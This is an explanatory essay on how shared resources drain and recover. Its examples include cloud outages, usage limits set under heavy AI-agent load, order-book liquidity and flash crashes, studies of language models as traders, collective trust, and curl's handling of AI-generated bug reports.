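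AWS had another such failure in October 2025, described in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. A software fault made DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend, unreachable from 11:48 p.m., and engineers had restored its address records by 2:25 a.m. But customers can start new virtual machines on a physical server only if another AWS system holds a current lease on it, and many leases had expired during the outage. The system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish and were queued again, which AWS calls "congestive collapse".

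The database was working, but the system made no progress with the leases until 4:14, when engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the machines that managed the leases. The restarts cleared the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease. Customers still had trouble starting virtual machines until the afternoon, partly because a backlog had formed in the next system. The incident did not involve AI agents.

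### Is a stuck server like an empty lake?

A stuck server recovers if clients stop for long enough, but not while they behave as before. Its failure is therefore neither permanent collapse nor temporary exhaustion, the two main kinds in the fishing and quota examples. The closest match is the doubling lake with 8 tons left, which also needs users to hold back before it can recover.

Overfishing removes the fish that would have bred, so the stock takes time to recover even if all fishing stops, and it cannot recover once the last fish is gone. An overloaded server, by contrast, still has all its capacity but is wasting it. If every client stopped sending requests, the server in the example would clear its queue in 15 seconds. Its operator can also force this pause without anyone's agreement, by discarding requests or restarting the machine.

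This also limits when retrying is good advice. Retrying rescued the agents in the HiveMind tests, but it does harm when the server works on requests that clients have already abandoned. Agents may make this more likely by retrying at several levels. If a software kit tries each request three times, and the agent runs the whole step three times when it gets errors, one step can produce nine requests. People also repeat requests, and *On the Evolution of End-to-end Congestion Control in the Internet* compares unnecessary retransmission to users who keep pressing "Reload" in their browsers.

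A strict quota helps here because it rejects requests before they reach the queue. An agent whose request is rejected gets an error, but the quota may be keeping the server out of the stuck state.

### The size of the next allowance

The allowance refills every day or week, but its size is a second stock that changes more slowly. The provider sets that size, not a clock or a growth rate, usually after seeing what users cost. Over the past two years, agents that run for hours have made some users very expensive.

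On 28 July 2025, Anthropic emailed Claude subscribers to say that it would add weekly limits to the existing five-hour ones a month later. According to the email, which thebestmoshe (2025) posted on a forum in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic was adding them because account sharing, the resale of access, and people running Claude Code around the clock in the background were "impacting system capacity for all". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*, one of the new limits covered all models and another only Claude Opus 4. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

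Anthropic said that one user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands" in model usage (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even $20,000 is the price of a hundred such plans, though Anthropic may have valued the usage at its list prices, which would overstate the cost of providing it. These figures don't measure how much the heaviest users slowed the service for everyone else.

Access later recovered. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company was doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans and ending a peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) dates the announcement to 6 May. Anthropic had just agreed to use all of a SpaceX data centre, with more than 220,000 processors. A week later it temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly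 limits by 50%, with the offer due to end on 19 August, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). A permanent increase of 25% took effect on 14 September, Saini (2026) reported in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*. If both percentages refer to the standard limit, a subscriber with 100 units a week in April had 150 in June and has 125 now.

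Anthropic bought more computing capacity, partly because of demand from the heavy users, who hadn't cut back to let the resource recover. Overfishing a lake does not bring in new fish this way. Heavy use of a computing service can shrink each user's allowance this year and enlarge it the next, if enough users pay.

GitHub's Copilot shows what can happen when subscription fees don't cover the cost of use. In April 2026, GitHub paused new sign-ups for its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans and tightened the limits on individual plans (GitHub, 2026). GitHub said that long agent sessions running in parallel now regularly used far more computing than the plans had allowed for. According to Neowin's *GitHub halts new Copilot signups amid soaring usage and rising costs*, a handful of requests could commonly cost more than a month's subscription. Existing subscribers could stay and upgrade, and the free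 plan remained open, but the monthly reset didn't help people who wanted to join one of the paused plans.

Under the credit billing that GitHub introduced in June, heavy users pay for more of their own use than they did under the earlier arrangement, which had come under strain. Light users now subsidise them less, and GitHub has less reason to cut everyone's allowance when a few people run agents all night.

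The same growth in agent use reached GitHub's main service, where programmers store and share code. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that the company began a plan in October 2025 to increase capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 had decided that it needed to prepare for thirty times its current scale. Months of outages followed or overlapped with this planning. In *An update on GitHub availability*, Fedorov (2026), GitHub's chief technology officer, promised improvements and blamed much of the trouble on unexpected load from agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* questions this explanation and asks why the same load hasn't broken other vendors' services. That seems a fair question, and it makes these outages weaker evidence of overuse than the changes to Copilot. *The Pulse* also describes a developer who decided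 to move open-source projects elsewhere because the outages kept interrupting work, and users like this may not return even after the service recovers.

Small public websites are in a worse position than either company. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, took some small code-hosting sites offline while competing to collect training data for language models. The traffic resembled a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with requests to make it unusable, but it was accidental. A site can come back as soon as the crawlers leave, but its owner gets no subscription fees from them and so has little reason to buy capacity for their next visit. Blocking crawlers or asking every visitor to log in is cheaper, though requiring a login also makes access harder for people who didn't cause the problem.

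### When a reset stops protecting users

Suppose 100 people pay $25 a month for a plan with a generous weekly allowance. Ninety of them cost the provider $5 each, and ten, who run agents continuously, cost $200 each. The total is $2,450, just below the $2,500 in fees. Each weekly reset restores everyone's full allowance, so a commons problem would be hard to see from one week to the next.

Suppose ten of the light users start running agents continuously too. Eighty people then cost $5 each and twenty cost $200 each, for a total of $4,400. The provider could cap each person's use at $100 a month, which would bring the total down to $2,400 and let it keep the plan at its old price. This month's use would then have halved the heavy users' allowance for next month, even though every weekly reset worked as promised.

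The provider could instead raise the price to $44. If the light users won't pay more than $30 for a service they rarely use, they leave. The twenty who stay cost $200 each to serve, so the price has to rise again, to $200, and the cheap plan is gone even though no computer has broken. As in an overfished lake, the decline feeds itself, because losing light users raises the average cost, which drives out more of them. The cap, by contrast, lowers costs until the plan can pay for itself, and then the provider has no reason to keep shrinking the allowance.

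A resetting resource therefore behaves like a regrowing one over a longer period if heavy use now reduces what the provider offers later, and if the users are still there when that happens. Flat prices make the first condition likely. Charging per unit makes it less likely, and heavy use can then lead the provider to offer more, because it earns money on every request. The second condition can hold for an agent's owner, who may subscribe for years, but not for an agent that finishes its job in an hour, before the provider reviews the plan.

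Even for the owner, holding back alone achieves little. A heavy user in the example who gave up $100 worth of computing would lower the cost per subscriber by one dollar. In a plan with a million subscribers, the saving would be too small to notice. Users would also find it hard to know how much restraint is enough, because they can't see the provider's accounts as they could see the stock in the lake. This is another reason to expect limits set by the provider to work better than instructing agents to use the service sustainably.

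If a provider closes a service, users can't bring it back by stopping their use, because they have already stopped. By the definition used for the lake, that is a permanent collapse for as long as the provider keeps the service closed. Anthropic and GitHub didn't go that far. Anthropic lowered its limits and then raised them, while GitHub restricted some access to Copilot and changed how it charged for it.

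## How does market liquidity drain and refill?

Thousands of traders in a financial market decide separately how much to offer and can change that amount in milliseconds, whereas a computing provider may change its customers' allowance a few times a year.

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of traders' unfilled offers to buy or sell. Each offer is a limit order, which states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. Suppose traders are offering to sell 300 shares of a company at $100.00, 500 at $100.01 and 900 at $100.02, while the most anyone offers to pay is $99.98. The spread is the gap between the best selling and buying prices, here two cents. A buyer who wants 1,000 shares right away gets 300 at $100.00, 500 at $100.01 and 200 at $100.02. The next buyer has to pay at least $100.02, though nothing about the company has changed.

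Market depth, the number of shares for sale within two cents of the best price, fell from 1,700 before the purchase to 700 after it. Resilience is how quickly depth returns as traders post new offers.

### A stock made of offers

Depth fits the definition of a commons because anyone with access to the exchange can use it, and the shares one buyer takes are gone for the next. But the people who supply depth hope that somebody will take what they offer. Market makers are firms that post offers to buy and to sell at the same time. In the example, one could earn two cents a share by buying at $99.98 and selling at $100.00.

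A market maker loses money if the price moves against it before it can resell, or if the other side knew something it didn't. When that risk grows, the market maker can widen its spread, offer fewer shares or cancel its offers, so the order book can empty without a single trade. Stopping all trading for an afternoon wouldn't preserve the depth either, because market makers would earn nothing and have less reason to post offers.

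The users and suppliers of liquidity are also largely the same people. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which uses data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, reports that most participants mix limit orders with market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. A trader building up a holding often accepts other people's offers to sell while posting offers to buy.

### How the gap closes

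Obizhaeva and Wang (2013), in *Optimal trading strategy and supply/demand dynamics*, worked out how best to buy a large block of shares within a fixed time, such as a day. The best strategy depends mainly on how the order book refills.

In their model, sellers offer q shares for every dollar of price, so a purchase of x shares raises the lowest asking price by x/q. Part of that rise, λx, is permanent. (Economists usually put this down to other traders reading a large purchase as a sign that the share is worth more.) New sell orders close the rest of the gap, which after time t has shrunk to

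x(1/q − λ)e^(−ρt).

The constant ρ is the resilience of the order book. Orders arrive at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, as water did in the example of the well in wet ground. The gap halves every ln 2/ρ units of time, whatever its initial size.

One of Obizhaeva and Wang's settings has 5,000 shares on offer per dollar, a starting price of $100, and ρ equal to 10 per trading day of 390 minutes, which gives a half-life of 0.0693 days, or 27 minutes. Suppose someone buys all 10,000 shares on offer between $100 and $102, and none of the resulting price rise is permanent.

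| Minutes after the purchase | Shares on offer between $100 and $102 | Lowest asking price | New shares per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $102.00 | 256 |
| 27 | 5,000 | $101.00 | 128 |
| 54 | 7,500 | $100.50 | 64 |
| 81 | 8,750 | $100.25 | 32 |

A logistic stock would not grow in the first row and would grow fastest in the second. The order book refills fastest when the price range is empty, so emptying it is never permanent as long as ρ is above zero. If half the initial price rise were permanent, the book would refill in the same way, but around a price of $101.

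The best trading strategy is nearly the reverse of good fishing. A fisher on a logistic lake should leave half the fish in the water, but Obizhaeva and Wang's trader, who needs 100,000 shares by the end of the day, should start by opening a gap in the order book. If the gap has a half-life of 27 minutes, the best plan is to buy 8,333 shares at once, 83,334 steadily through the day, and 8,333 at the close. The first purchase attracts new sellers, and the steady buying then takes their offers at a pace that keeps the gap constant, so sellers keep coming. The final purchase is large because the trader doesn't care what happens to the book afterwards, much as the cooperating loggers in Willis and colleagues' forest could gain by clearing it in the last round.

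The plan saves 1% to 7% of the trading cost compared with buying evenly all day, depending on how much of the price rise is permanent. If the half-life is under a minute, the plan saves at most a third of one percent.

Obizhaeva and Wang take the behaviour of the people who post orders as given and describe it by a single constant, ρ. If ρ is zero, the order book never recovers from a trade. Whether an empty book refills therefore depends on ρ, which stands for other people's willingness to trade and can only be found by measurement.

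### How fast real books refill

Jeremy Large's *Measuring the resiliency of an electronic limit order book* (2007) shows that liquidity doesn't always recover smoothly after a large trade. In over 60% of cases, the order book for Barclays shares on the London Stock Exchange did not refill reliably. When it did refill, the half-life was about 20 seconds. Large measured refilling by the orders that a trade provokes, so ordinary new orders could still fill the gap later in the other cases.

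Degryse, de Jong and colleagues (2005), in *Aggressive Orders and the Resiliency of a Limit Order Market*, found a more dependable recovery. After orders large enough to move the price, depth and spread returned to their initial levels within 20 changes of the best prices. According to an earlier version, Degryse, de Jong and colleagues (2002), the market was the Paris Bourse from March to August 1998, where no firm had the job of market maker. That version also gives the average time between orders. If each change in the best prices corresponds to one order, which is a rough assumption, 20 changes took four to five minutes for shares in large companies and 17 to 26 minutes for shares in small ones, where orders arrived less often.

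Two features of the Paris data probably make recovery look easier than it is. Traders sent large orders when the spread was relatively small, so the averages are weak evidence of how the market recovers from a trade made when the spread is wide. The data also covered only the offers at the best price. When a buyer takes all of those, the next price up becomes the best one, and more shares may already be on offer there, so depth measured this way can rise even though the book as a whole has lost shares.

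Wuyts (2012), in *The impact of aggressive orders in an order-driven market*, used a statistical model of a market without market makers to simulate a very large order. Spread, depth and the balance between the two sides returned to normal within 15 orders. Recovery has probably become faster in clock time. Chlistalla (2011), in *From Minutes to Seconds and Beyond*, found that liquidity on electronic markets returned within seconds and that almost no trace of a shock remained after three minutes. Chlistalla attributed the speed to trading programs that monitor markets for temporary imbalances, though the results differed between markets.

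Fast refill also helps explain how investors can trade far more than the order book holds at any one time. They split a large order into many small ones. In the simulation in *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026), fast traders post new offers between the pieces, and the book hardly changes while the order goes through. A commons that refills this quickly seems almost impossible to exhaust, as long as the fast traders stay.

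### When refill itself fails

In the model of Chevalier, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), *Optimal Execution under Liquidity Uncertainty*, resilience isn't constant. The speed of refill rises and falls at random with market activity, and the market can switch abruptly between states with more or less liquidity. A trader who planned for a half-life of 27 minutes may find halfway through the day that it has become three hours.

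Where the new offers appear can matter as much as how fast. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II*, simulated traders who post offers around a reference price,

a × (fundamental value) + (1 − a) × (current price),

where the fundamental value is what the asset is worth apart from the day's trading, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the asset is worth $100 and panic selling has pushed the price down to $90. With a at 1, new offers appear around $100 and pull the price back. With a at 0, they appear around $90. The book still refills, but nothing brings the price back up.

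Novotny then added investors who had bought with borrowed money and had to sell when the price fell too far. Their sales pushed the price lower and forced further sales. The shock faded when the price was strongly anchored to fundamental value, but sustained itself when the anchor was weak. The order book became thinner when market makers withdrew, but that alone did not start a crisis.

This last result could be too reassuring. Novotny's simulation adds market makers who can leave to a population of simple traders who keep posting offers by a fixed rule whatever happens, so the book never loses its basic supply. Real books have no traders who must stay, as events in 2010 and 2025 showed. Novotny also defines a crisis by how often one side of the book is empty, not by how far the price falls.

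### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling on worries about Greek government debt before they crashed in the afternoon. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate US markets, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report that September. They concentrated on the E-Mini, a widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. In the early morning, traders were offering to buy nearly $6 billion worth of these contracts. By 2:30 p.m., before the crash began, that had fallen to $2.65 billion.

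At 2:32, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. But volume was a poor guide to depth. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

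By 2:45, offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise, even though the program kept selling until about 2:51.

The order book recovered while its heaviest user was still drawing on it, which could not happen in an overfished lake. The five-second pause probably worked by giving buyers a chance to notice how low the price was and decide to come in. It was too short for ordinary refill to explain the recovery, because with the 20-second half-life that Large measured, five seconds would close only about a sixth of a gap.

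*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of every E-Mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders followed their usual pattern as the price fell. They bought at first, then sold to keep their holdings small. They had always been willing to hold only a few contracts, which was enough on a normal day but far too little to absorb 75,000.

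In individual shares, suppliers did withdraw together. Many firms used programs that stopped trading automatically after a large price move, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. When many of these programs stopped at around the same time, some orders reached placeholder offers at absurd prices, which firms had never expected anyone to accept. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. By about three o'clock, most shares were trading at ordinary prices again.

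Each firm's check was sensible on its own, but the firms were all reacting to the same price moves, so they left at the same time without planning to.

### A slower return in October 2025

The crypto market crashed in a similar way on 10 October 2025, after the United States threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, but depth took far longer to return. Many traders had bought cryptocurrencies with borrowed money, and exchanges automatically close such positions when the collateral runs low. NDTV Profit's *One Year After $19 Billion Crash, Crypto Faces A New Reality* reports that exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within a day.

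*When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025), by Kaiko, which sells crypto market data, describes how bitcoin order books on several exchanges looked empty for several minutes as market makers pulled back. On some exchanges, almost the only substantial offers to buy were 4% or even 10% below the current price. Traders whose positions had to be sold at that moment had to accept those lower prices.

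Much of the depth had disappeared before the worst of the selling. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) tracks 184 cryptocurrency contracts on Hyperliquid, an exchange that shows which account posted each offer. Total depth within 1% of the price fell from $1.12 billion on the morning of 9 October to $742 million a day later, and to $284 million by 8 p.m. UTC on 10 October, as the forced sales took hold.

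The same paper counts "effective providers", a number that is high when many accounts supply similar amounts and close to one when a single account supplies nearly everything. The average per contract fell from 8.7 at six that evening to 2.8 at nine, then recovered most of that loss to reach 6.9 at midnight. At the lowest point, 134 of the 184 contracts had fewer than three. Hyperliquid's depth also seems to have recovered reasonably well, since at least half of the measurements up to 3 November were $891 million or higher. The depth figures may not be fully reliable, because the paper lists a larger maximum for a single contract than for the whole exchange.

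Bitcoin's depth elsewhere recovered less. In CfC St. Moritz's *Did the October 10 Crash Permanently Reshape Crypto Liquidity?*, Thomas Probst, an analyst at Kaiko, says the average amount on offer within 1% of the price was $8 million to $10 million before the crash. It fell to about $3 million within hours, then levelled off at around $6 million, and liquidity declined further in early 2026. Amberdata, another data company, measured depth differently and found a similar shortfall. Its figure reached $48 million on 1 October and was $29 million three months after the crash.

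The book did refill, but towards a smaller capacity. The equation for refill proportional to the gap treats capacity, K, as fixed. In a market, K is the amount that suppliers are willing to offer in calm conditions, and a crash can reduce it for months. Suppliers may fear another loss, and they may also have fewer customers. The value of open bets on bitcoin's price more than halved in the six months after the crash, according to NDTV Profit. A thinner book isn't necessarily a failure of refill if fewer people need it, though those who do still pay more to trade.

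By 7 October 2026, bitcoin's depth within 1% of the price was about $11.7 million, according to CoinDesk research that Arab 48's *بعد عام على الانهيار* (2026) reports. That is above Probst's pre-crash range, but the two sources may not cover the same exchanges, so it's hard to be sure the recovery is complete. Depth in a group of smaller cryptocurrencies had declined. Bitcoin's depth also fell by about 12% between 7 and 8 October, even though there was no crash.

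In the fishing games, a stock that stays low for months would suggest that somebody is still taking too much. Here, market depth stayed low even though traders were placing fewer bets than before. Depth comes from other people's willingness to take a risk, so traders can't restore it just by betting less.

### Language models as traders

An experiment on whether AI agents would drain a market of liquidity has to let them decide whether to refill it. In Obizhaeva and Wang's model and Novotny's simulation, liquidity refills according to a rule the researchers wrote, so neither can show how a language model would behave as a liquidity supplier.

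Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) describes a simulated stock market with a persistent order book, in which language-model agents post limit orders as well as accept them. The prompts make some agents value investors, others trend followers and others market makers. The agents supplied liquidity, and the market showed sensible pricing as well as bubbles and slow reactions to information. The agents' choices refill the book, but only within their assigned roles. Lopez-Lira found that the agents kept closely to their instructions, so one told to be a market maker may go on posting orders when a real firm would have withdrawn. A book that recovers in this simulation is therefore weak evidence that a real one would.

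*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning et al., 2025) tested language models in a laboratory market that regularly produces bubbles and crashes among people. The models mostly priced the asset near its fundamental value, and their strategies varied less than people's do. The experimenters had told them that value, which gave them a strong anchor, in Novotny's terms. Bitcoin traders had no known value to go by on 10 October, so the models' apparent stability may not carry over to a market like theirs.

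The lack of variety among agents is more worrying for market depth. If many agents estimate value in the same way, they may also decide at the same moment that posting offers has become too risky. Too many agents declining to trade could then damage the market, whereas the problem in Mori and Johnson's experiments was too many agents requesting a unit at once.

Central banks have mainly discussed this risk as herding. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of advanced AI models could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve had raised a similar concern in a speech that February. Both warnings were about what could happen, not a crash that AI agents had caused.

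Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested language models for herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They gave the models the decisions from classic experiments in which people tend to copy earlier traders. The models relied more on private information than people do and so herded less, though instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd. This is somewhat reassuring about agents that copy one another. It is less relevant to agents that share a model, a data feed or a rule for when to stop, and so may act alike without observing one another. The firms that withdrew from individual shares in 2010 similarly shared a reaction to falling prices.

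Instructions to be careful could make such a withdrawal more likely. An agent that stops posting offers when the order book looks thin makes it thinner, which gives the next cautious agent more reason to stop. In a fishing game, by contrast, stopping when the fish stock looks low helps the lake recover.

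## How does trust wear down and come back?

The market makers who withdrew in October 2025 could still watch prices and return when the risk looked smaller. Someone who has stopped dealing with a group of people has less evidence of whether the group has improved, because most of that evidence would have come from further dealings.

Trust in a group becomes a commons when outsiders can't tell its members apart. A member who abuses that trust gains from it, while outsiders become more suspicious of all the others. Only abuse depletes this shared trust. Trust in one person isn't a commons, since someone who abuses it mainly ruins their own reputation.

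### One name for many people

Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, treat the reputation of a region's produce as a common-property stock. Shoppers can't judge an apple until they eat it and can't trace it to a grower, so what they will pay for the next one depends on the quality of the region's apples as a whole. Suppose 100 growers share a label. If one of them spent $1,000 on better fruit, and this improved the label's reputation enough to earn every grower another $20, the group would gain $2,000 but the grower who paid would get back only $20.

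Growers who share a reputation choose a lower quality than would be best for them as a group, just as fishers take too many fish. Winfree and McCluskey find support for minimum quality standards. They also analyse an arrangement in which each grower keeps quality up only as long as the others do, and discuss both remedies for Washington State apples. A sticker identifying the grower would remove the problem, because each grower would then have a separate reputation to lose.

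In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the economist Jean Tirole (1996) studied groups whose members come and go, unlike Winfree and McCluskey's growers, who stay in business together. In his model, a group's reputation is made up of its members' individual reputations. Outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they also judge members by how the group has behaved. Some members are always honest, some never are, and the rest are honest if it benefits them.

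In this model, a short burst of cheating can damage a group for a very long time. Members who took part may later be found out, so they have less to gain from honesty and keep cheating. Outsiders can't reliably tell who cheated, so they entrust less to everyone in the group, including people who join later. Newcomers whom nobody will trust have little reason to be honest, so the suspicion is still justified after the original cheats have left. The group can rebuild its reputation under some conditions, but good behaviour has to last long enough for honesty to become worthwhile again, so a brief crackdown may have no lasting effect. In an earlier paper, *Persistence of Corruption*, Tirole describes honesty as an investment that yields little where people are generally suspicious and a lot where they generally trust each other.

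*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2016) found that firms that share a brand and its reputation can have stronger reasons to invest in quality than firms on their own. This happens, for example, when the brand starts with a low reputation and the main concern is quality control.

### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

How long a group suffers for one member's abuse depends on how heavily people weigh bad conduct against good. The best-known study of this question appears in the psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). In it, 103 college students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant in their community and rated how much each would affect their trust in its management. Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle, meaning that trust is much easier to destroy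 than to create.

The comparison is hard to make fairly because good management consists mostly of days on which nothing happens, and it isn't obvious how many of those days should equal one definite event like a cover-up. The students were also predicting how they would feel about an imaginary plant.

Later surveys found the same asymmetry, but it depended on what people already thought. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again counted for more overall, but mainly among people who were neither clearly for nor clearly against the technology. The others tended to interpret events in line with their existing opinion. Cvetkovich and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran one survey about nuclear power and another about the food supply.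 People's judgements again depended on their initial trust in the industry and on whether the news was good or bad. A group with a good reputation can therefore survive some bad news, while a group with a bad one may get little credit for improving.

These surveys asked about imagined events. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, watched people lose and regain trust in a laboratory game played over several rounds. In each round, a participant could pass money to a partner, the sum grew, and the partner chose how much to give back. Partners let the participants down at first and behaved reliably afterwards. Participants trusted them again after enough reliable behaviour, and did so sooner if the partner had promised to change.

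If a partner had deceived participants as well as letting them down, trust did not fully recover, even after a promise, an apology and consistently reliable behaviour. The promise also sped up recovery less than it did without deception. A laboratory game can't show what would happen over years, but the result suggests that letting someone down lowers the stock of trust, while deceiving them lowers the level to which it can refill, much as the October crash did to the depth of the bitcoin market. This would fit the research summarised in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White, 2005), in which people trust those who seem knowledgeable, similar to themselves and honest. Someone who has caught a partner lying has reason to doubt that later good behaviour is sincere.

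### Slow repair and sudden loss

A simple model can show how rare abuse has to be for trust to stay high. Let T be trust on a scale from 0 to 1. A good encounter closes 5% of the gap to full trust, so T becomes T + 0.05(1 − T), and an abusive one halves T. (These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.) At T = 0.8, a good encounter adds 0.01 and an abusive one removes 0.4, so it takes 22 good encounters to make up for one abuse.

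If a fraction p of all encounters is abusive, the average change in trust per encounter is

0.05(1 − p)(1 − T) − 0.5pT.

Trust fluctuates around the level at which this is zero, which is

T = 0.05(1 − p) / (0.05(1 − p) + 0.5p).

| Abusive encounters | Trust settles near |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.29 |

So even when nine encounters in ten go well, trust is less than half its full level. If the abuse then stops, half the gap to full trust closes in about 14 encounters, because 0.95¹⁴ is just under a half.

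Now suppose the encounters are with 100 people whom nobody can tell apart, and ten of them are always abusive. If one of the ten reforms, trust settles at 0.50 instead of 0.47. All 100 gain equally from this, but only the reformer has given anything up.

In this model, trust can recover from any amount of past abuse as long as the encounters continue, much as an order book refills. The surveys suggest that this is too optimistic when trust is very low. If distrustful people discount good news, trust near zero will grow slowly, as a fish population does when few fish are left.

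People can also stop dealing with a group they distrust. Suppose they do so once T falls below 0.25. Two abuses in a row are always enough, because T is below 1 and each abuse halves it. If 10% of encounters are abusive, it takes 110 encounters on average for two abuses to occur in a row. Dealings will often end sooner, because an abuse can come before trust has recovered from the last one.

After that, nobody sees any good conduct, so T stays where it is. If it stopped at 0.2, two good encounters would lift it back above the cutoff, but those encounters can't happen. Trust stays low even if every abuser has left, so the collapse is permanent, like the lake with no fish. The distrust can also rest on a mistake that nobody discovers, because people who avoid a group never learn whether they still need to. People who trust too much soon find out by being harmed.

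The cutoff is less final if trust can rise without direct experience. Memories may fade, or someone with a good reputation may vouch for a newcomer. The suspicious side can also allow a small trial, as GitHub does in its bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws. Since 27 July 2026, GitHub has held researchers to a higher threshold, but those who don't meet it can still make up to four initial submissions. GitHub (2026) considers that enough for a newcomer with a genuine finding to demonstrate skill. In the model, four good encounters would raise trust from 0.2 to 0.35.

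### Bad reports, then too many good ones

Like GitHub's researchers, most people who report flaws to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, are strangers. When AI tools made reports easy to write, projects began to restrict who could send reports and what they could send. A project might do this because it no longer trusts the people sending reports, or because its maintainers, who look after the code and are often volunteers, don't have time to read them all. These reasons are easy to confuse, but trust and reviewing time recover differently. Maintainers have new reviewing time each day, however much was wasted the day before, though they still have to review any leftover reports.

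The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has published figures throughout. In September 2025, its security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Assessing each report took from hours to several days and usually occupied several team members.

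The project had paid for confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the bounty confirmed 87 of them and paid out more than $100,000. In earlier years more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed a surge in "AI slop", unchecked reports written by language models. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026, and that none of the twenty received by then that year described a vulnerability. The project ended the bounty on 31 January. Stenberg said the aim was to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports.

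Before that, Stenberg had tried to deal with reporters one at a time. In a talk that LWN covered, he described adding a form that asked whether they had used AI. Three or four people said yes, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day. The team couldn't tell careful reporters from careless ones, so it could only change the rules for all of them, and careful researchers lost the chance of a reward too. This is the situation in Winfree and McCluskey's model, and it is the best evidence in curl's case that trust in the group had fallen. Worthless reports also took up the team's time.

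In March 2026 the project went back to taking reports through HackerOne, a platform for handling them, but without a bounty. This lets us separate the two problems.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Three or four a week in September | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

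The spring figures come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Asked how the project had achieved them, Stenberg replied that it had done nothing differently and that the tools had changed. Removing the reward may still have helped, but maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they were seeing the same trend. In the model's terms, the rate of abuse fell mostly for reasons other than punishment or restraint. The curl team could notice the change because it had never stopped accepting reports. During its weeks away from HackerOne, people could still send them privately through GitHub or by email.

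Better reports made maintainers' shortage of time worse. A maintainer can dismiss nonsense fairly quickly but has to study a plausible report. Stenberg notes in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that higher-quality reports take longer. The same slides include figures from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 in engineers' time to review at half an hour each. Many reports are also duplicates, because people run similar tools on the same code. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-balancing program HAProxy, has received reports of the same flaw several days in a row, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

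In July 2026 the curl team accepted no vulnerability reports, though customers with support contracts still got full service. The announcement, *curl summer of bliss* (2026), set the reopening for 9 a.m. on 3 August. The team needed only a rest. If it had closed because of distrust, it would have waited for some sign of better conduct before reopening. Stenberg wrote afterwards in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers had felt relief within days. They reviewed proposed features that had been waiting and returned to neglected parts of the code. Several other projects also took a break.

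The break didn't reduce the number of reports. By October, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg was describing all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. He wrote, "We aim to not drown." From 26 October, the project asked people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities publicly, so that outsiders could help to assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too, and Stenberg accepted this risk. The change is hard to explain by a loss of trust in outsiders, since the project was asking them for more help.

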